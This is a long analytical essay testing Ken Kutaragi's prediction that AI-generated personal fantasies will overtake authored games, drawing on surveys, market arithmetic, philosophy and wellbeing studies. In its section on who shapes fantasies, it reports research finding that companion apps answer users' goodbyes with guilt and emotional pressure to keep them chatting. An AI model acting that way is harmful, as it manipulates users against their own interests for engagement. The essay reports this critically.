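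Famous directors and company executives do not represent the whole industry, but a large survey gives a broader view. The Game Developers Conference questioned more than 2,600 people in 69 countries for its industry report of November 2026 (Takahashi, 2026, *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*). Forty per cent use generative AI, a slight rise, but more than half think it harms the industry (Lane, 2026, *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report*). IT之家's *GDC调查：40%游戏产业从业者在使用AI，55%对其持批评态度* (2026) reports that 55 per cent are critical of AI and that 57 per cent of its users, or about 23 per cent of everyone surveyed, use it every day. One reason critics give is that people lose their skills (PC Format, 2026, *40% twórców gier korzysta z generatywnej AI*).

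So fewer than one in four people in the industry use AI daily. The survey measures use and opinion, so it cannot show whether any team has become smaller or faster. Its results do suggest that studios are less likely to give up authored games altogether. *All The Video Game Studios That Refuse To Use Generative AI* (Grayson, 2026) lists studios that have ruled the technology out, and they will presumably keep making authored games for as long as people buy them.

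### Whether a game needs an author

Kaneko's point about desire is part of a broader argument that a good game needs an author's intention. A horror game, for example, has to frighten players at one moment and let them relax at the next. According to this argument, somebody has to want players to feel this way, and an AI cannot make a good game because it does not want anything.

But the desire can come from humans instead of the AI. The producers in Zhejiang want people to watch the next episode, and they keep the storylines that get them to. The AI can generate cliffhangers without caring whether anyone is in suspense. Chess also had no single author. Generations of players who wanted a better game altered its rules without planning the game that exists today, and the queen got her modern move only in the late fifteenth century.

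Open-ended games also weaken the argument, because players already create much of the meaning themselves. Players of *The Sims*, who look after a simulated household, invent feuds and love affairs that the designers never wrote. The critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in their 1946 essay *The Intentional Fallacy* that readers should not judge a poem by what its author meant to do. If the same is true of games, a player could find a generated world moving even though nobody meant anything by it.

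Defenders of authorship can answer that somebody still designed the household and decided that its members get hungry, tired and jealous. Minecraft's best-known monster, the creeper, began when the game's creator, Markus Persson, mixed up the height and length of a pig. Persson saw that the mistake was frightening and kept it. An AI could easily have produced the misshapen pig, but someone had to recognise that it was worth keeping. This kind of authorship is mostly selection, and it suits Kutaragi's idea of AI as a partner, in which a person chooses from what the AI proposes.

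The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) that game designers shape what players care about and what they can do, so games let people try ways of acting that they would not have found alone. For example, someone who has never wanted to run a railway, and would not have asked for timetables, may spend a month absorbed in them because a designer made them matter. People who turn their own fantasies into content may miss such experiences because they do the choosing themselves.

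Nguyen shows that players benefit from goals that come from outside themselves, but not that they need a human author. An AI could also suggest the railway, and might choose it well if it knew what the player had enjoyed before. It would then have to hold her to the timetable when she got frustrated and asked for the trains to run on time. A company that charges her by the hour for her fantasies has a strong incentive to give in to her, which a designer who finished the game years ago can't do.

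## Who would want generated fantasies, and whether the market could grow a hundredfold

Millions of people already act out invented stories with AI, mostly in text, some for hours a day. Premise 3 is that people will come to prefer this kind of entertainment to authored games. So far, users have spent much more time than money on it, and the hundredfold market growth Kutaragi mentioned would require a great deal of both.

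### Time and money spent on AI characters

On Character.AI, the best-known role-play service, people chat with characters mostly written by other users, such as film heroes, teachers and invented boyfriends. In mid-2025 it had about 20 million users a month, and the company said they spent an average of more than an hour a day on it. Its sales were running at roughly $30 million a year. If only a fifth of those users opened the service on a given day and stayed for an hour, the company earned about two cents per hour of use.

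The analytics firm Appfigures expected people to spend about $120 million through phone app stores in 2025 on companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner. Players spent almost 1,700 times as much on games that year, based on the market researcher Newzoo's total in Wccftech's *Games Revenue Hit a Record $201.6 Billion in 2025*. The true ratio is smaller because many companion app users pay on a company's website instead, but those payments are unlikely to close much of a gap that size.

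These services are cheap partly because text is cheap to generate. A generated world costs $1 to $4 an hour to run, and someone who enjoys chatting for two cents may not want to pay a hundred times as much to see the same story. But moving pictures could attract people who find typing to a chatbot dull.

ChatGPT offers a broader test of demand, since its users can start a role-play at no extra cost. Aaron Chatterji, David Deming and colleagues sorted about a million conversations by topic for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) and found that games and role-play made up 0.4 per cent of messages. But in December 2025 OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers and hobbyists access to hundreds of models, reported that role-play made up about half of the text its users exchanged with models whose weights anyone can download. Both results make sense if a small minority role-plays a great deal and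 seeks out models with fewer restrictions.

Teenagers are keener. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed about 1,000 of them in 2025 and found that nearly three-quarters had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. The most common reason they gave was entertainment. But Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025 over safety concerns, so companies may not be free to serve the age group that likes these services most.

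The romance game Love and Deepspace sells much the same fantasy as a companion app. Its tens of millions of players date a handful of handsome men and have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the game. It probably earns more in a year than all the companion apps in Appfigures's count, even though its writers decided who the men are and what they say. This is one of the few direct comparisons between authored and generated fantasies, and the authored one is well ahead. But the game also had far better graphics than the chatbots of 2025, so the result could change once generated characters look as good.

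Kutaragi's evidence of demand is the AI-made drama series he described to 高村. Short dramas, most of them with human actors, earned about 50 billion yuan in China in 2024, more than the country's cinemas. People will pay for brief, formulaic stories, but they are choosing among fantasies that somebody else invented for a large audience.

### A chatbot inside Dragon Quest

Conversation with an AI may attract more people as part of a game than as a replacement for one. In 2026 the publisher Square Enix and Google announced Oshaberi Slimey, or Chatty Slimey, a companion powered by Google's Gemini models for the online role-playing game Dragon Quest X. Players can ask Slimey what to do next or which equipment to use, and it bases its advice on their progress, inventory and screenshots. They can also talk to it aloud, about the game or about a bad day at work.

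Yuji Horii, who created Dragon Quest, explained at a Google Cloud conference in Las Vegas why he chose to use AI for a companion who travels with the player. According to Automaton's *Dragon Quest creator wants AI game characters to feel like real “friends”* (2026), he had wanted the townspeople in the first game to sound as much like real people as possible. AI could now make them answer, but he said that "simply replacing townspeople with AI wouldn't be fun", so the towns and their inhabitants stay as the designers wrote them.

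Horii also thinks that people who would be embarrassed to befriend an ordinary chatbot will find it easier to befriend a game character. If he is right, games could become how many people first get used to AI companions. That would fit Kutaragi's idea that communication will become content, but it would make authored games more useful to the new entertainment. Horii was describing his hopes at an event run by his project partner. Square Enix had tested a beta version but had not yet decided on a launch date.

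Epic Games had already tried something similar in May 2025, when it let Fortnite players recruit a Darth Vader who answered them in an AI copy of James Earl Jones's voice. Players got him to swear within hours and shared recordings of it. Showing them to other people was evidently part of the fun.

### What players object to

Level-5, the Japanese studio behind the football series Inazuma Eleven, streamed a programme about its upcoming games on 10 September 2026. Viewers on social media suspected that AI had made some of the video, as 小林優介 (2026) reports in *「レベルファイブ」代表が新作映像での生成AI使用を謝罪*. Two days later the company's president, Akihiro Hino, apologised for using AI. He said he had wanted the show to be flashy, according to Shion Kaneko (2026) in *レベルファイブ日野社長、“AI盛り込みトレイラー発表会”について「派手にしたかった」ためと弁明*, and promised that the games themselves would not contain "careless" AI output.

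The apology came within two days, which suggests that Hino thought the anger could hurt the company, but it doesn't show how many viewers minded. The word "careless" also leaves him free to use AI output that someone has prepared with care.

Quantic Foundry, a company that studies why people play games, surveyed about 1,800 players in late 2025 on how they felt about generative AI in games. About 85 per cent were negative, and more than 60 per cent chose the most negative answer available. Players disliked AI-made art, music and stories most and minded less when AI adjusted a game's difficulty. People who volunteer for surveys about games probably care more about the use of AI in them than someone who plays puzzle games on a phone.

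Players do not always act on these opinions. Since 2024, the PC games shop Steam has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI, and roughly one in five games released there in the first half of 2025 carried such a notice. Arc Raiders, a shooter released in October 2025, carries one because it used AI to produce some of its characters' lines from recordings of actors. A Eurogamer reviewer gave it two stars out of five and objected strongly to the voices, but it sold more than 12 million copies within about three months.

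Those sales are good evidence that many players will tolerate some AI in a game they like. They do little to show that players want AI to generate a whole game, since people built nearly everything that made Arc Raiders popular. Sales of other games with AI notices are hard to interpret because many of those games come from small teams and would have sold badly anyway.

The objections may also apply less to private fantasies. Players complain that AI companies trained their models on artists' work without permission, that studios use the models to avoid hiring people, and that the results look poor. The complaint about training applies to any generated picture. But no studio would have hired an artist to illustrate one person's daydream, and people may forgive rough pictures in something they made for themselves. Someone could therefore boycott a game over an AI-made trailer and still talk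 to an AI character in private.

### Friends, rivals and old favourites

Players have an enormous choice of new games and mostly ignore it. In *The State of Video Gaming in 2026*, Matthew Ball (2026), an investor and analyst who writes about the industry, finds that the number of PC games released each year has risen 150 per cent since 2019. He calculates that new games get 4 to 7 per cent of playing time on PCs and consoles, and that four titles account for half of that. The top franchises, all between 9 and 33 years old, hold a steady 45 per cent.

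Friends are one reason people stay with old games. A teenager who plays Fortnite because her classmates do would gain little from a better shooter that only she could play. Ball argues that when players leave, a game gets worse for those who remain because they have fewer people to play with. This effect could make Kutaragi's prediction more likely to come true. If generated fantasies drew away one in five players of an online game, the others would wait longer for a match, and some would leave too, even if they had no interest in fantasies.

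A private world also makes competition difficult. It can include a very strong opponent, but other people have little reason to admire a victory when the winner could have asked for a weaker opponent. A chess rating means something because every player faces the same rules and can't change them during a game. Computers have been able to beat the best humans since the late 1990s, but huge numbers of people still play chess against each other because they want an opponent who minds losing and want other people to recognize their improvement.

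Neither point applies to every game. Many people play puzzle games or long, story-driven role-playing games alone and never compare scores. Premise 3 is most plausible for them, especially for those who play mainly to spend time with the characters.

People can also share their fantasies. Roblox, a platform where users build worlds for one another, took more than 4.5 per cent of spending on games outside China in 2025 and has accounted for 60 per cent of the growth in that spending since 2021, by Ball's count. In a worldwide survey of 5,339 players for Bain's *Gaming Report* (2026), a third of those aged 13 to 17 wanted open worlds that users create, compared with 15 per cent or less of those over 50. If the teenagers keep this taste as they get older, AI daydreams will have many more customers by 2040, but if they grow out of it, the number may hardly change.

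The same survey suggests that tastes differ too much for any one kind of entertainment to replace the rest. Players split five ways on which experience they wanted most, and no answer got more than 26 per cent. Bain takes this as a reason for studios to choose their players carefully, though it could equally be a reason to generate a different world for each person. But three-quarters of players were looking for a new game, most of them in categories they already loved, which authored games serve well.

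Premise 3 therefore looks true of a minority who already like role-play, and perhaps of a larger group of solitary players once the pictures improve. It is probably false of players in general for at least the next decade. Generated worlds that friends can enter together would have a much better chance of appealing to most players, but many of those worlds would be games.

### The 3,000 trillion yen

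Kutaragi's prediction about the market is separate from premise 3. If people stopped buying games and spent the same money on generated fantasies, premise 3 would be true but the market would not have grown.

Kutaragi's starting figure of over 30 trillion yen for the world market is sound. 角川アスキー総合研究所's *ゲーム業界のデータ年鑑「ファミ通ゲーム白書 2026」発刊* (2026), a release from the Japanese research company that publishes a yearbook on the industry, estimates the market at 32.1 trillion yen in 2025, including games, extra content, in-game purchases and subscriptions, but not consoles. That is about $215 billion at the company's exchange rate of 149.62 yen to the dollar, the average for 2025. Ball's estimate of $195.6 billion, or about 29 trillion yen at that rate, is about a tenth lower.

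The larger figure has much less support. In GamesRadar+'s machine translation, Kutaragi said the market "might reach around 3,000 trillion Yen", and Đorđe P's version has the same number. Neither includes a date or a calculation. The number is a round hundred times his starting figure, so he may have meant only that the market would become vastly larger. He used the same multiple when he told 高村 that an AI partner could do the work of a hundred people.

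Taken literally, 3,000 trillion yen is about $20 trillion at the 2025 exchange rate, or $18.8 trillion at a weaker rate of 160 yen to the dollar. That is four to five times Japan's annual output and roughly the size of China's economy. It is also about 17 per cent of world output, which was around $117 trillion in 2025, while games now account for less than 0.2 per cent.

Divided among 8.2 billion people, a games market a hundred times larger would come to about 365,000 yen ($2,440) per person per year. Today's market comes to about 3,900 yen. In India, $2,440 is most of the country's annual output per person, so people in rich countries would have to pay far more than the average.

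The biggest spenders would have to pay even more. According to Bain, the top fifth of spenders account for about three-quarters of spending on games. Newzoo forecasts 3.70 billion players in 2026, as reported in GamesBeat's *Global players could reach 4 billion by 2029*. If spending followed the same pattern, the top fifth of those players, 740 million people, would each have to spend about $20,000 a year.

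### How fast the market would have to grow

The figure is easier to reach by a later date, because the world economy will have grown. The table assumes that world output rises by 5 per cent a year, including inflation, and that the yen keeps its value against the dollar.

| Time to grow a hundredfold | Growth needed each year | Share of world output at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 58% | 10.5% |
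| 20 years | 26% | 6.5% |
| 30 years | 17% | 4% |
| 50 years | 10% | 1.5% |

Professional forecasters expect much slower growth. Wccftech reports that Newzoo expects 5.1 per cent a year, to $234.4 billion in 2028, and at that rate a hundredfold increase would take about 93 years. The consultancy BCG (2025) predicts "an explosion of new gaming content and players", partly because of AI, but forecasts growth of only 6 per cent a year to 2030, at which rate a hundredfold increase would take about 79 years.

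Such forecasts mostly extend recent trends and could easily miss a new medium. A company can also grow a hundredfold in a decade, as Amazon did when its sales rose from about $148 million in 1997 to $14.8 billion in 2007. But Amazon was taking customers from a retail trade already worth trillions of dollars. The new spending on games would also have to come from somewhere, and the games market is already more than a thousand times the size Amazon was in 1997.

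Adding players would provide only a small part of a hundredfold increase. The world has 2.2 people for every current player, so even if everyone alive took up the new entertainment, each person would have to spend about 45 times as much as the average player does now. GamesBeat reports that Newzoo expects growth in players to slow and companies to depend increasingly on earning more from existing players.

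People could spend more by using the service for longer or by paying more per hour. Newzoo's figures work out to about $58 per player in 2026, or 16 cents an hour if the average player plays an hour a day. For the market to reach $20 trillion, the average person on Earth would have to spend about $6.70 a day.

| Price per hour | Hours per day for everyone on Earth |
|---|---|
| $0.16 | 42 |
| $1 | 6.7 |
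| $2 | 3.3 |
| $4 | 1.7 |

People don't have enough time in the day for the market to grow a hundredfold at today's prices. At $2 an hour, everyone, including babies and people who earn less than $2 an hour, would have to use the service for more than three hours a day.

Kutaragi's figure would be less extreme if AI made the world economy grow much faster. If it grew by 10 per cent a year for 30 years, $20 trillion would be only about 1 per cent of world output. That share would still be more than five times what games have now, but it is at least imaginable. Kutaragi did not mention such a boom in the quoted remarks.

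### What the figure would have to include

Kutaragi said the result would no longer be called a game, so the market he has in mind presumably includes other things. Adding the rest of entertainment is not enough for a hundredfold increase. By the accountancy firm PwC's broad definition, entertainment brings in about $3 trillion a year, including games, film, television, music, publishing, advertising and internet access. Travel and tourism contribute about $11 trillion more, including the businesses that supply them, and governments and families spend nearly $6 trillion on education. The total is roughly $20 trillion.

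To reach that figure, generated experiences would have to bring in as much as all the world's media, holidays and schools do now. Some of that spending could shift to generated worlds. A person might visit ancient Rome in one instead of flying to the modern city, or practise French with an AI shopkeeper. But tourists mostly pay for transport, beds and meals, and a generated holiday would attract them partly because it was so much cheaper. If a $20 generated holiday replaced a $2,000 trip, the entertainment market would gain only $20 of the $2,000 that the travel industry lost.

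A popular technology can shrink a market, as happened with recorded music. Worldwide revenue from recordings fell by around 40 per cent between 1999 and 2014, even though the internet had made almost any song available at any time. The same could happen with generated fantasies if many companies offer them and computing keeps getting cheaper. Premise 3 could then be true and the market could still become smaller than it is today. Companies would also be competing with ordinary daydreams, which are free.

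## Whether living in one's own fantasies would be good

In Đorđe P's translation, Kutaragi predicted entertainment that could "change human sensibilities". The Japanese word was probably *kansei*, which covers taste and the capacity to be moved. Sensibilities can change for the worse, and the GamesRadar+ headline ends with the remark that all this is "apparently supposed to be a good thing".

### What people would gain

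Most people can imagine far more than they can make. A nurse who has been adding to an imaginary city since she was twelve can describe it to her friends, but she can't walk around in it unless she learns to draw, model and program, or pays people who can. AI could remove most of that work and expense. Photography did something similar for portraits, which had once required a painter. Cheap cameras also led people to take many dull pictures, but few families would want to give up their own.

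Generated games could also suit each player better. Push Square (2024) reported that Sony's Asad Qizilbash, who leads PlayStation's move into film and television, expects AI to allow "customized experiences for each player". A big-budget game has to please millions of people, so it can't do much for someone who loves sailing ships and hates combat, or for a player whose hands shake. Difficulty settings help a little, but a generated world could adapt much more, though two friends could no longer compare how they beat the same monster.

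Fantasy is also useful in itself. *Introducing the addictive daydreaming scale* summarises research suggesting that children use it to cope with separation from their parents, and that it can help people try out roles, plan, and get some relief after a trauma. A generated fantasy might do some of this better than a private one. Someone who dreads telling her father that she is leaving the family business could rehearse the conversation with a character who replies.

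### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument on the other side in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, but believes that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out for a few hours to choose the next two years of experiences. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in for life, and he used this to argue against the view that only experiences matter:

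- If people cared only about how their lives feel from the inside, they would have no reason to refuse the machine.
- On reflection, they would refuse it.
- So they care about something else as well.

To show that the machine would be bad for people, the argument also needs the premise that what they care about on reflection is a good guide to what is good for them. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, can deny this premise because people often want things that do them no good.

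The conditional in the argument is fairly safe if the machine never breaks down and nobody outside needs the user. Nozick dealt with the worry about other people's needs by letting everyone else plug in too. He suggested that people might want three things besides experience. They might want to do things, not merely feel as if they were doing them. They might want to be a certain kind of person, such as brave or kind, which somebody floating in a tank is not. And they might want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

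The claim that people would refuse is the weakest part, because they might refuse for other reasons. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard suggested that they may be attached to the life they have. To test this, he told 72 students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along because of a mistake, and asked whether they wanted to leave. Each third of the students got a different description of the real life that awaited them.

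| Real life outside the machine | Would stay | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| No description | 46% | 54% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If contact with reality mattered more than anything else, nearly all the students offered a real life in Monaco should have left. Half stayed, which is hard to explain unless they valued the life they knew. But attachment can't be the whole explanation, since about half of the students given no description of their real life gave up everything familiar for it, and its most obvious attraction was that it was real. With only 24 students in each group, the difference between 46 and 50 per cent is too small to be meaningful.

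Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that people's choices also depend on the apparatus. About 29 per cent of their participants said they would enter Nozick's machine, but 53 per cent said they would take a pill that gave them similar experiences. A tank is more frightening than a television. These results support a weaker claim than Nozick wanted to make, that many people give reality some weight but will give it up for enough in return.

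### A fantasy the user directs

Someone in an AI-generated castle differs from someone in the tank in Nozick's experience machine mainly because she knows where she is. She doesn't believe she is a knight, just as a reader of *War and Peace* doesn't believe she is in Moscow. Much of the horror of the tank comes from the deception, which a generated world doesn't require.

She also acts in the fantasy. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people in virtual worlds make real choices, whereas Nozick's machine runs a programme that the user selected beforehand. If the castle's gatekeeper asks a hard riddle and she works out the answer, she has really solved a riddle. But if the system accepts any answer once she gets annoyed, she only feels clever, which was Nozick's first objection. A directed fantasy therefore escapes that objection only to the extent that it doesn't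 give way to the user's wishes.

Robert Nozick's point about character applies in part. Controlling a brave knight doesn't make anyone brave, although practice at speaking up might make a shy person bolder. His objection to man-made reality is too broad if it counts against an evening in a generated castle, because it would count equally against novels and chess.

The largest difference from Nozick's experience machine is that a user of AI daydreams can stop and go to bed. Nozick asked about spending a whole life in the machine, and almost any pleasant activity looks bad if it takes up a whole life. For an ordinary user, the question is how many hours she would spend in the daydreams and what she would otherwise have done with that time. Kutaragi raised a similar worry in 2022, when he objected that headsets cut people off from the real world.

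### When daydreaming takes over

Some people already lose many hours a day to fantasies without any technology. The Israeli psychologist Eli Somer named this condition maladaptive daydreaming in 2002 and defined it as "an extensive fantasy activity that replaces human interaction" or interferes with study, relationships or work. It is quite unlike ordinary mind-wandering. *Maladaptive Daydreaming* (Soffer-Dudek and Theodor-Katz, 2022) describes typical sufferers as following an elaborate plot that may continue for years. They often start a session on purpose, perhaps with music or while pacing, feel a strong urge to go on, and are ashamed afterwards.

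Soffer-Dudek and Theodor-Katz also made the first systematic estimate of how common the disorder is. They gave a questionnaire to 383 Jewish Israeli adults, and 4.2 per cent scored high enough to suggest they had it. Many people who score high on questionnaires are really describing worries or poor concentration, so the researchers interviewed high scorers from two groups of students and confirmed the diagnosis in 60 per cent of them. Multiplying the two figures gives their estimate of 2.5 per cent. But they interviewed only 15 students, and the 4.2 per cent was 16 people, so the true rate could easily be half the estimate or well above it. Rates in other countries may also differ.

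The harm can be severe. In one study that Soffer-Dudek and Theodor-Katz cite, almost half of the maladaptive daydreamers were unemployed and more than a quarter had attempted suicide. Most studies recruit people from online support groups, who are probably among the worst affected. Psychiatric diagnostic manuals do not yet include the condition, but in another study everyone who had it also had a recognised disorder, most often one related to anxiety, depression or compulsion. Daydreaming might cause some of this misery, but miserable people also have more reason to escape into daydreams.

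Soffer-Dudek and Theodor-Katz think most people never become addicted to daydreaming because they can't daydream vividly enough. The AI daydreams Kutaragi predicts would supply the pictures, music and continuing story for them, so people who have never had a compelling daydream could become addicted. But AI daydreams might also be easier to limit than ordinary ones, which a person can have anywhere, because a session on a screen costs money, leaves a record and can end at a fixed time. Existing research can't settle this because it studied people who imagined their daydreams themselves.

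### What companion chatbots do for loneliness

The nearest controlled evidence comes from trials of AI companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results. In one experiment, people chatted with an AI for 15 minutes, talked to a stranger online, watched YouTube or did nothing. Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ) after talking to either the AI or the stranger. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The AI group had only 54 people, and the researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, though the result held when they put most of them back. In a second experiment, 314 people completed a week of daily chats, and the AI again reduced their loneliness.

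The 2026 review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* mentions a six-week study in which students who used an AI companion designed for wellness ended up with better emotional and general wellbeing than students who did not.

Other trials that lasted for weeks have been less encouraging. In one of the largest, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Average loneliness fell very slightly over the month, but so did time with other people. Because every group used a chatbot, the fall could have been due to the holidays or the season.

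The differences between groups were tiny, with regression coefficients of 0.03 or 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. Voice users were a little less lonely than text users, and people given personal topics were a little lonelier than those who could choose any topic. People who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. However, Fang and colleagues did not assign how long people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to longer use.

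Three trials had better comparison groups:

- Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to talk to the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups showed no significant overall difference in social health or relationships.
- Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks and compared them with 1,506 who talked to it once. The daily conversations had no discernible benefit for mental or social health.
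- Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 new students to text a stranger from their year, chat with a supportive AI called Sam or write one sentence in a journal each day. After two weeks only those who had texted a person were less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

Sam did improve the students' mood compared with the journal. That fits the 2024 results, because a conversation can comfort someone for an evening without making them less lonely a week later. The psychologist Dunigan Folk told 404 Media that chatbots could be "social junk food". But the British Columbia trial did not compare Sam and human partners on entirely equal terms. According to the 2026 review, the students who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, and Sam may not have remembered earlier chats.

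The Replika trial is the most relevant to Kutaragi's prediction because it compared an AI character with games. It gives no reason to think that spending ten minutes with the character instead of playing games does anyone much good or harm.

### Longer use and lost company

Ten minutes a day is very little. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. An average Character.AI user spends that long on the app in two or three days. The evidence on heavier use comes from studies that followed people who chose to use chatbots that much.

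Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People whose use stayed intense reported lower wellbeing, largely because they also spent less time with others in person. This is the closest study to generated fantasies, since much of what Character.AI offers is role-play. But the links were weak, and nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey. The researchers also measured later chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time, so losing touch with friends could have caused both the intense use and the lower wellbeing. Some users do quit, as about a quarter of those who answered the second survey had done.

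An experiment from November 2026 tested the loss of company more directly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation and saw more people in person, but their general mood did not change. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment among the 442 people who replied.

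About 84 per cent of these users had turned to AI mainly for practical tasks, and during the break some of them asked friends or colleagues for help instead. A private fantasy would compete with whatever people do in the evening, rather than replace that kind of conversation. For someone who would otherwise meet friends, the loss of company could be larger than in this experiment, but someone who would have watched television alone has much less to lose.

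Research on ordinary games is reassuring about time spent playing. Matti Vuorre and colleagues followed nearly 39,000 players of seven games for six weeks and concluded in 2022 that playing time had little or no effect on wellbeing. Hiroyuki Egami and colleagues studied lotteries that Japanese shops held for scarce consoles, including the PlayStation 5, between 2020 and 2022. They reported in 2024 that winning a console improved people's mental wellbeing, though the benefit may have been larger than usual because of the pandemic. Generated worlds may be more like these games than like a chatbot that asks about the user's day. But none of the studies tested people who spent hours a day in a world designed to anticipate their wishes. Loneliness is also a poor measure of what Nozick cared about, because a contented person in the tank he imagined would not feel lonely.

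### Whether imagination would weaken

Novel readers have to picture scenes that a film would show them. In a 1986 experiment by Patricia Greenfield and colleagues, children heard unfinished stories as radio plays or watched them on television, then made up the endings. They added more new elements after the radio versions. If the pictures caused this difference, a machine that supplies all the pictures could leave its users with less practice at imagining their own.

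Image generators can have a similar effect on adults. In 2024, Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues asked 60 people to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar after seeing an example. Those who used an AI image generator stuck more closely to the example and had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those who worked unaided. Seeing a polished picture first probably makes it harder for people to keep their own vaguer ideas in mind. Someone who asks for a picture of her imaginary city may accept the machine's version and forget her own within a week.

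Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a more mixed result with short stories, also in 2024. Readers rated stories as more creative when the writers could ask an AI for ideas, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more alike. AI daydreams could similarly improve many people's fantasies while making them more alike.

Both experiments gave people a task and little time. Someone who has worked on an imaginary city for twenty years has strong opinions about it, and she has to consult her own picture of it to notice that the system has put the harbour on the wrong side. Used this way, the system helps her develop her own fantasy instead of giving her one to watch. Kutaragi seems to want this kind of use, since he told GameWatch that simply extending existing frameworks with AI is not enough. But correcting the system takes effort, and it will always produce something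 nearly right that she could accept instead.

People may also miss the work of making things. Đorđe P (2026), in *Hideo Kojima says AI lacks what makes the creative process fun*, quotes Kojima as saying that AI creation is not a form he finds "particularly interesting". Kojima has spent forty years making games with large teams, but the nurse would not have had a team to make her city if AI hadn't generated it.

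### Who would shape the fantasies

The company running the system decides how its model fills in the details a user leaves open. It could pick whatever looks most natural, but it could also put a sponsor's beer in the tavern or end each evening just before the gatekeeper reveals his secret. The user would have trouble noticing because she never had a complete picture to compare with the result.

A company could use everything a person has ever asked for to tailor cliffhangers to her, as the micro-drama producers tailor theirs to an audience. PC Gamer reports that Nishino expects Sony's AI to suggest to players the next "gameplay moment, subscription, accessory, or merchandise". He was talking about Sony's platform, not fantasies, but in a world that AI generates around the player, a suggestion could come from a character she loves.

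Wanting the next episode is also a poor sign that the last one did her any good. Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly their AI sought a relationship with the user. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when their weekly conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. A company that chose its design based on first impressions, or on how much people wanted to come back, would overrate the relationship-seeking AI.

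Some companies' companion apps already go beyond friendliness and pressure users to stay. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes to popular companion apps and found that the apps answered more than a third with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments, such replies kept people talking longer.

How a company charges would affect how much use it encourages. If it sells hours or advertising, it gains when people stay longer. If it charges a flat monthly fee, then at today's computing costs it would earn more from customers who seldom use the service, as a gym does. That protection against overuse would weaken as computing got cheaper, and a company might still want users to be too attached to cancel.

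The company could also change the fantasy or shut it down. In February 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app, and many users grieved as if their partner had become a stranger. The maker of a finished, offline game can't change or withdraw it once someone owns the disc. A world model on a home computer would give users similar protection, provided they could choose which model filled in the details.

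## How much weight Kutaragi's forecast carries

Kutaragi gave no data for his October prediction, so its appeal rests largely on his reputation for seeing the last great change in games before others did. He has made forecasts about entertainment since the 1990s, and most are now old enough to check.

### 3D games at home

His best forecast was the one behind the first PlayStation. In a lecture that Ritsumeikan University published in 2018, he recalled seeing *Luxo Jr.*, John Lasseter's short film about two desk lamps, in 1986. Each frame had taken a computer tens of minutes to draw, but Kutaragi hoped that a home console would one day draw such pictures in real time. A few years later, workstations could draw 3D scenes in real time, but they cost about 30 million yen and reacted a few tenths of a second late.

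Almost every game designer Kutaragi met thought 3D games were impossible. Trip Hawkins, whose company 3DO was developing a rival console, told him not to be silly when he asked why the console's pictures weren't real-time. Staff in Namco's arcade division called his claim a lie until they saw the hardware, then asked the same day to make games for it. "Everyone told us we would fail," he told Cena (2024) in *PlayStation creator Ken Kutaragi says Sony execs opposed device*. Sony had sold 60 million PlayStations by November 1999, according to *Sony Smackage* (Sheff, 1999).

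Arcade machines using technology from American military simulators already cost only one or two million yen, so Kutaragi had good reason to think a home version was probably a matter of time. But he says he kept the idea to himself, even inside Sony, because it sounded so absurd. So there is no dated public forecast to check, and nobody knows how many of his other private hunches were wrong. He could also make the home version prediction come true by designing the chips, whereas in 2026 he is mostly predicting what other people will build.

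### The PlayStation 2 as a new medium

By 1999 he was making his forecasts in public. *New Millennium for Computer Entertainment* (Kutaragi, 1999), the slides for his keynote at a chip conference, describes three steps: "sound synthesis" in 1988, "graphics synthesis" in 1994 and "emotion synthesis" in 2000. He predicted that the PlayStation 2 would bring an "era of media synthesis", in which the machine would produce content by algorithm and simulate physics, behaviour and emotion. Game Developer reported at the time that the console would simulate how characters "think, act, and behave", as part of Sony's plan for entertainment beyond games.

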